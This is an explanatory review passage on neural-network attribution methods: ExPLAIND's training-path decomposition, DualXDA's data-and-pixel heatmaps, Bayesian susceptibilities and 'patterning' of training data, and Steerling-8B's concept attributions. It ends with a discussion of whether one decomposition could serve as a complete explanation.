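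Developers of language models mostly use more complicated training rules, commonly AdamW. AdamW averages the gradients of recent steps, so an example continues to move the parameters after the step that used it. It also rescales the movement of each parameter and applies weight decay. Eichin and colleagues extended the formula to AdamW and gave weight decay its own entries, since it doesn't come from any example.

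The calculation was tested on three small networks: one that told cats from dogs, one that recognised handwritten digits and one that added numbers modulo 113. With each gradient averaged over 100 points, the entries reproduced every classification the networks made. With ten points, they reproduced only 74.8% of the addition network's predictions. The results confirm that the approximation is accurate enough, but they reveal little about what the scores mean, because the formula would be exact for any network trained this way.

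Removing parameters is a better test. The researchers ranked the digit network's parameters by total importance and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, leaving the output layer alone. With 70% to 99% of the parameters removed, the network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains after each round, and its output probabilities stayed closer to the original network's. The parameter scores therefore do predict the effect of an intervention.

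The scores for training examples predict much less. Eichin and colleagues retrained on random subsets of the data and measured how well the scores predicted the new outputs. For cats and dogs, ExPLAIND's correlation was 0.06, against 0.05 for both TracIn and a version of TRAK that uses one trained model. For digits, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and usually worse than TRAK, although it did best when only a thousandth of the data was missing. A decomposition can therefore add up exactly and still be nearly useless for predicting what the model would do if it were trained on other data.

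Eichin and colleagues explain that their scores describe one specific training run, whereas the retraining test concerns the average run. For example, if the two-weight model starts from weights of (2, 0) instead of zero, training on A and B still ends at (2, 1). But the untrained model now outputs 2 on the new input, and the shares of A and B are −1 and 3. A's share has changed sign even though the two finished models are identical. Eichin and colleagues also say that ExPLAIND isn't designed to provide causal explanations.

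### ExPLAIND on grokking and language model training

ExPLAIND can still suggest what to test. Eichin and colleagues used it to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. By about step 800, their transformer for addition modulo 113 was nearly perfect on its training examples, but its accuracy on new sums was close to zero and didn't reach 100% until step 1,939.

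Nanda and colleagues had earlier divided grokking into memorisation, circuit formation, and a clean-up in which weight decay removes what the network has memorised. ExPLAIND's scores showed the last stage in more detail. The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The attention layer and the MLP block then became more influential, and finally the input and output layers adjusted to what the middle of the network had learned.

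The researchers tested this by copying the attention layer and the first MLP layer from the finished network into a new one that was otherwise random. The new network learned to handle unseen sums within 200 steps, without memorising first. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. Putting the finished network's outer layers into earlier checkpoints raised their accuracy by over 15%, while other combinations lowered it. These transplants provide causal evidence, which the scores alone could not.

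One finding in this study required analysing data and components together. Eichin and colleagues examined how each training sum influenced each test sum through the output layer. After memorisation, this influence began to vary in regular cycles with the difference between the two answers. This pattern fits the circular representation of numbers that other researchers have found inside such networks.

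The researchers also applied ExPLAIND to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had only 37 checkpoints from its first phase of training, so they simulated one step at each checkpoint, using a new batch of text in 35 languages. MLP blocks accounted for most of the improvement until about step 60,000. After that, the attention layers began to contribute, and the middle and lower layers became more influential. The calculation took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one GPU.

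This study shows that the method can handle a larger model, but it gives up part of the joint account. To save computation, the researchers added up the texts in each batch before scoring, so the result identifies layers and stages of training but not particular texts. They also didn't test the two phases with an intervention.

The full table is too large to store. The sizes reported in ExPLAIND imply that the small addition network has roughly 100,000 parameters. With 1,939 training steps and 4,000 training examples, the table would need more than 700 billion entries for a single output. Computing only the sums of interest takes less computation, but the ExPLAIND analyses still took about 240 GPU hours, while training all the small models took under 5 GPU hours on a slower type of GPU.

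### DualXDA

Another way to extend the table is to start with the training examples and explain each example's share in terms of the input. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) proposed this for image classifiers, and *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2025) developed it further.

The method keeps the network up to its last layer and replaces that layer with a support vector machine. This is a classifier that tries to give the correct class a score higher than every other class by a fixed margin. Its weights, like those of the two-weight model, are a weighted sum of training points. If a(x) stands for the activations before the last layer, the score for a class is

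score(x) = Σₖ λₖ a(zₖ) · a(x)

where λₖ is positive for training examples that support the class, negative for those that count against it, and zero for many of the rest. Each term is one training example's share. DualXDA then uses layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the share back to the pixels of the new picture, and separately to the pixels of the training picture. The result is a pair of heatmaps for each training example. The heatmaps on the new picture add up, approximately, to the ordinary heatmap.

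In one case, a network correctly recognised a wolf, but the ordinary heatmap showed that the eyes and snout counted against that answer. Neither the heatmap nor a list of influential training pictures would have explained why. DualXDA split the heatmap by training example. In some training pictures of wolves, a clearly visible snout supported the answer. But the pictures that counted most against it were of foxes, and their heatmaps also highlighted the eyes and snout. The network apparently associated that kind of face more with foxes than with wolves.

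Yolcu and colleagues tested such explanations by erasing parts of a handwritten 2. According to the heatmaps, three of the five most relevant training digits mattered mainly because of the 2's upper arc. Erasing the arc reduced the shares of these three by about 67%, compared with 51% for the other two. Erasing the base reduced the shares of the three by about 60% and those of the other two by about 70%. The differences go in the expected direction, but they are moderate and come from this one example.

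On a dataset of animal photographs, the method was also 520 times as fast as the most efficient version of influence functions. It had the best average rank of nine methods across seven kinds of test, some of which involved retraining. It ranked second and fourth on two other datasets.

DualXDA is fast because it analyses only the last layer. It treats the earlier layers as given, so it does not measure how a training picture helped the network learn to detect snouts. It also replaces the last layer with one that behaves somewhat differently.

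Yolcu and colleagues prove that a training example's share equals the effect of giving that example slightly less weight, unless it lies exactly on the margin. This connects shares to interventions, but only to very small ones and only for the replacement layer. It doesn't carry over to the two-weight model, where giving A slightly less weight would change nothing because the model would still fit both points. Removing A completely, however, changes the output by 0.5.

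### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities start with a change in the data and measure how the network's parts respond to it. They use ideas from Bayesian statistics, which considers all the parameters that fit the data well instead of a single trained set. The posterior is a probability distribution over parameters that favours those with a lower loss:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w)) × prior(w)

Here L(w) is the average loss, n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the posterior favours low loss. In practice, the prior favours parameters close to the trained ones. To study one attention head, researchers hold the rest of the network fixed, sample the head's parameters from the posterior and average the resulting increase in loss. A high average means the data constrain the head tightly.

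The susceptibility of the head to a training example z is the rate at which this average changes as the data shift slightly towards z. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, calculate it without retraining, from the formula

susceptibility = −covariance(increase in loss from the head, loss on z − average loss)

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together. Suppose that the changes to a head that increase the overall loss the most increase the loss on z even more. More data like z would then make those changes less probable, so the average increase in loss would fall and the susceptibility would be negative.

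Repeating this for every head and example produces a table with a row for each head and a column for each example. For small changes,

change in the heads = table × change in the data

Researchers can solve this equation for the change in the data, which Wang and Murfet call patterning. Suppose there are two heads and two kinds of text:

| | Adding text 1 | Adding text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head P | 2 | 1 |
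| Head Q | 1 | 1 |

To change P by 1 and leave Q alone, we need an amount a of text 1 and an amount b of text 2 that satisfy 2a + b = 1 and a + b = 0. The solution is a = 1 and b = −1, which means adding text 1 and removing the same amount of text 2. Adding text 1 alone would also have changed Q. With real data there are far more examples than heads, so there are many solutions, and the method takes the smallest one.

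The scores in Mechanistic Data Attribution also estimate how an example affects a chosen head. Patterning covers many parts of the network together, so it can aim to change one part while limiting the effect on others.

### Two experiments with patterning

Wang and Murfet first tried to control induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. They calculated susceptibilities for each token in its training text and looked for the main patterns in them. The second strongest pattern distinguished tokens that continued an earlier repetition from other tokens, and separated the induction heads and the heads that support them from the rest.

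They then trained new models, four at each setting, multiplying the loss on the repetition tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. At 2 and 4, they formed earlier and were stronger. Ordinary models usually had one induction head, while those trained at 4 often had three. Chen and colleagues found only a delay, but they removed influential text from a single period of training, whereas Wang and Murfet suppressed repetition throughout.

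Suppressing repetition also changed how the heads responded to numbers and word endings. The second experiment is more informative because the right data, unlike repeated text, would have been hard to pick out by hand.

In one experiment, transformers learned to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. A network can do this by checking the nesting or, more simply, by checking that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The two rules disagree only on sequences that have equal numbers of each but are badly nested, such as "))((". The training data contained no such sequences, so a network using either rule could classify all of it correctly. Researchers could find out which rule a network used by testing it on the missing sequences.

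Wang and Murfet wanted to choose which rule the networks learned. According to Bayesian theory, when two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower local learning coefficient has the higher posterior probability. The coefficient measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the allowed loss gets smaller. If the loss is w², the parameters with a loss below ε cover a range proportional to ε^½, so the coefficient is ½. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter around zero, the range is proportional to ε^¼ and the coefficient is ¼. The flatter solution has more posterior probability because it leaves more room for the parameters to vary.

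The researchers used susceptibilities to find sequences that would raise the coefficient of one rule but not the other. Correctly nested sequences with two extra closing brackets at the end were hard for networks that checked nesting. Sequences with nearly equal numbers of brackets seemed hard for networks that counted. Both rules reject all these sequences, so adding them to the training data does not show which rule is right.

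Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset. The table gives the networks' average accuracy on the missing sequences, which is high for those that check nesting and low for those that count.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both changes worked in the intended direction, but the second worked for an unexpected reason. The added sequences were meant to raise the coefficient of the counting rule, but they lowered the coefficients of both rules, and that of the nesting rule fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes small changes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that susceptibilities can help choose data, but weaker evidence that the theory explains why the data work.

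### The Bayesian assumption

Patterning assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions that a Bayesian posterior favours. Training follows one path through the parameters, but the posterior does not depend on any path. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and they count their successful experiments as support for it. The assumption could fail where the path matters, for example when a network learns one rule early and keeps it.

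Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, use a more limited version. They treat the neighbourhood of the current parameters as a small Bayesian model and calculate susceptibilities at successive checkpoints. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which the occupied cells connect the bottom to the top, and measured how the loss on cells that had to be occupied responded to the density of the grids.

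The result suggested that sparser grids would make connections easier to learn. When retrained on different mixtures, the model did learn to connect bottom and top faster from mostly sparse grids and more slowly from mostly dense ones. This is a real prediction about training, although someone might have guessed it because the path in a sparse grid more often depends on a single cell. The measurement also concerned the loss rather than any particular part of the network, so it connects data to behaviour but doesn't identify a mechanism.

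Some evidence suggests that susceptibilities detect the same structure as methods that look inside a network. Wang and Murfet cite a study that grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter model. Half of the groups matched internal features that sparse autoencoders had found in a 70-million-parameter model from the same family.

### Steerling-8B

The methods described so far analyse networks trained in the ordinary way. Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations of such networks are unreliable because nothing in training makes the explanations valid. Guide Labs designed its language model, Steerling-8B, from the start to provide input, concept and data attributions.

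Input attribution in Steerling is occlusion with the masks that the model saw during training. For concepts, the developers placed a module between the transformer and the output. It makes the logit of each possible next token y a sum:

logit(y) = contributions of all concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the concepts do not account for. For example, if "Obama" had a logit of 5, a concept for presidents might contribute 3, one for elections 1.5 and the residual 0.5. The sum is exact because the model computes its output this way, so changing a concept's strength changes the logit by a predictable amount.

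To train the module, Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. A model can therefore offer some explanations by design and remain useful. This is new evidence on Rudin's dispute about readability and accuracy.

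Steerling attributes an output to training data by retrieving the training texts whose internal representations most resemble the output's. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not causation, so a retrieved article about the 2008 election might have had no effect on the prediction "Obama".

They also don't claim that people can understand the whole model. The exact sum begins after the transformer layers, so it doesn't explain how those layers turned the words into concepts. A concept's name can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" carries hidden information about gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but a reader would misunderstand what had contributed.

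Steerling's three attributions work together in practice. A developer can find the concept behind a bad output, look up similar training texts and weaken the concept without retraining. But the attributions are still three separate calculations, and their results do not combine into one table, so nobody could tell from them which training texts caused the word "Barack" to activate the concept for presidents.

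| Method | Training data | Input | Internal parts | Do the scores add up to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExPLAIND | Examples and training steps | Not covered | Parameters and layers | Yes, with the untrained output and weight decay |
| DualXDA | Examples, through the last layer | Pixels | Only as a route from the last layer to the pixels | Approximately |
| Patterning | Tokens in their context | Not covered | Attention heads or whole solutions | No |
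| Steerling-8B | Similar texts, not causes | Tokens | Concepts | Only for concepts and the residual |

### Would one decomposition be one explanation?

Eichin and colleagues argue that studying data, components and training separately leaves important interactions unexplored. The two-weight model supports them, because the totals for data and input don't determine the entries. One could go further and argue that a complete decomposition would be a complete explanation:

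1. The input, the training data and the network's parts determine the output.
2. An exact decomposition can divide the output among all of them.
3. Anyone who has the decomposition can answer questions about each factor by adding up the right entries.

The first premise leaves out the network's design, its starting parameters and the order of the data, which also affect the result. In the networks that learned modular addition, how much freedom the attention heads had largely determined whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. That freedom is part of the design, so a table that takes the design as given doesn't include it.

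The exact path kernel is proof that the second premise is correct for parameters, examples and training steps. Researchers could add the input by applying input attribution to every entry, much as DualXDA applies it to every share. But they would have to choose an attribution method and often a baseline. Two exact methods can divide the same total differently, so there would be many complete decompositions and no obvious reason to call one the explanation.

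The third premise is false. The entries for A add up to +1, but the model's output would have been higher without A. The table shows how the finished weights and this particular training history produced a total of 4, but not what would have happened with other data, which is usually what people want to know when they ask about an example's influence.

A defender of the argument could replace the table of shares with a causal model, in which one can change the data, the input or a component and see the new output. The training program followed by the finished network is such a model. All three approaches can be seen as ways to estimate parts of its behaviour with less computation, and in that sense they share one subject. But running the program again is an experiment, and someone who could run it as often as they liked would still have to work out why the outputs differ.

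### Do different questions need separate explanations?

The opposite view is that there should be several explanations because there are several questions. This pluralist argument also has three premises:

1. To ask why something happened is to compare it with an alternative.
2. Alternatives that concern the input, the data and the internal route require different interventions.
3. An answer about one of them does not settle the others.

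The first two premises fit the horse classifier well, because cropping the tag from a picture and removing tags from the training data are different experiments. The third premise is also right in general. In the two-weight model, setting the second input feature to zero lowers the output by 2, but we can't infer from this what would happen without A.

No single set of scores answers every question, as pluralism holds, but that doesn't mean the three approaches should stay separate. Some questions involve more than one approach, and separate methods would miss the answers. DualXDA could explain why the snout counted against the wolf because it connected the input to the data. Similarly, patterning needs measurements of both the data and the attention heads to determine which text to add.

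No method in the comparison has answered a question that involves all three. Researchers could try to answer one directly in a small model by training it once with a set of news reports and once without. They would then run both versions on a sentence with and without the word "Barack", each time with a certain attention head intact and then ablated. Comparing the eight outputs would show whether the reports matter because training on them led that head to use that word.

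The difficult step would be finding the same head in both models. After training on different data, another head or several heads may perform its function, and ablating the head in the same position would then compare two unrelated parts. Researchers would first have to match the parts by what they do. They can identify induction heads by testing them on repeated random sequences, but nobody has a similar test for most parts of a large model.
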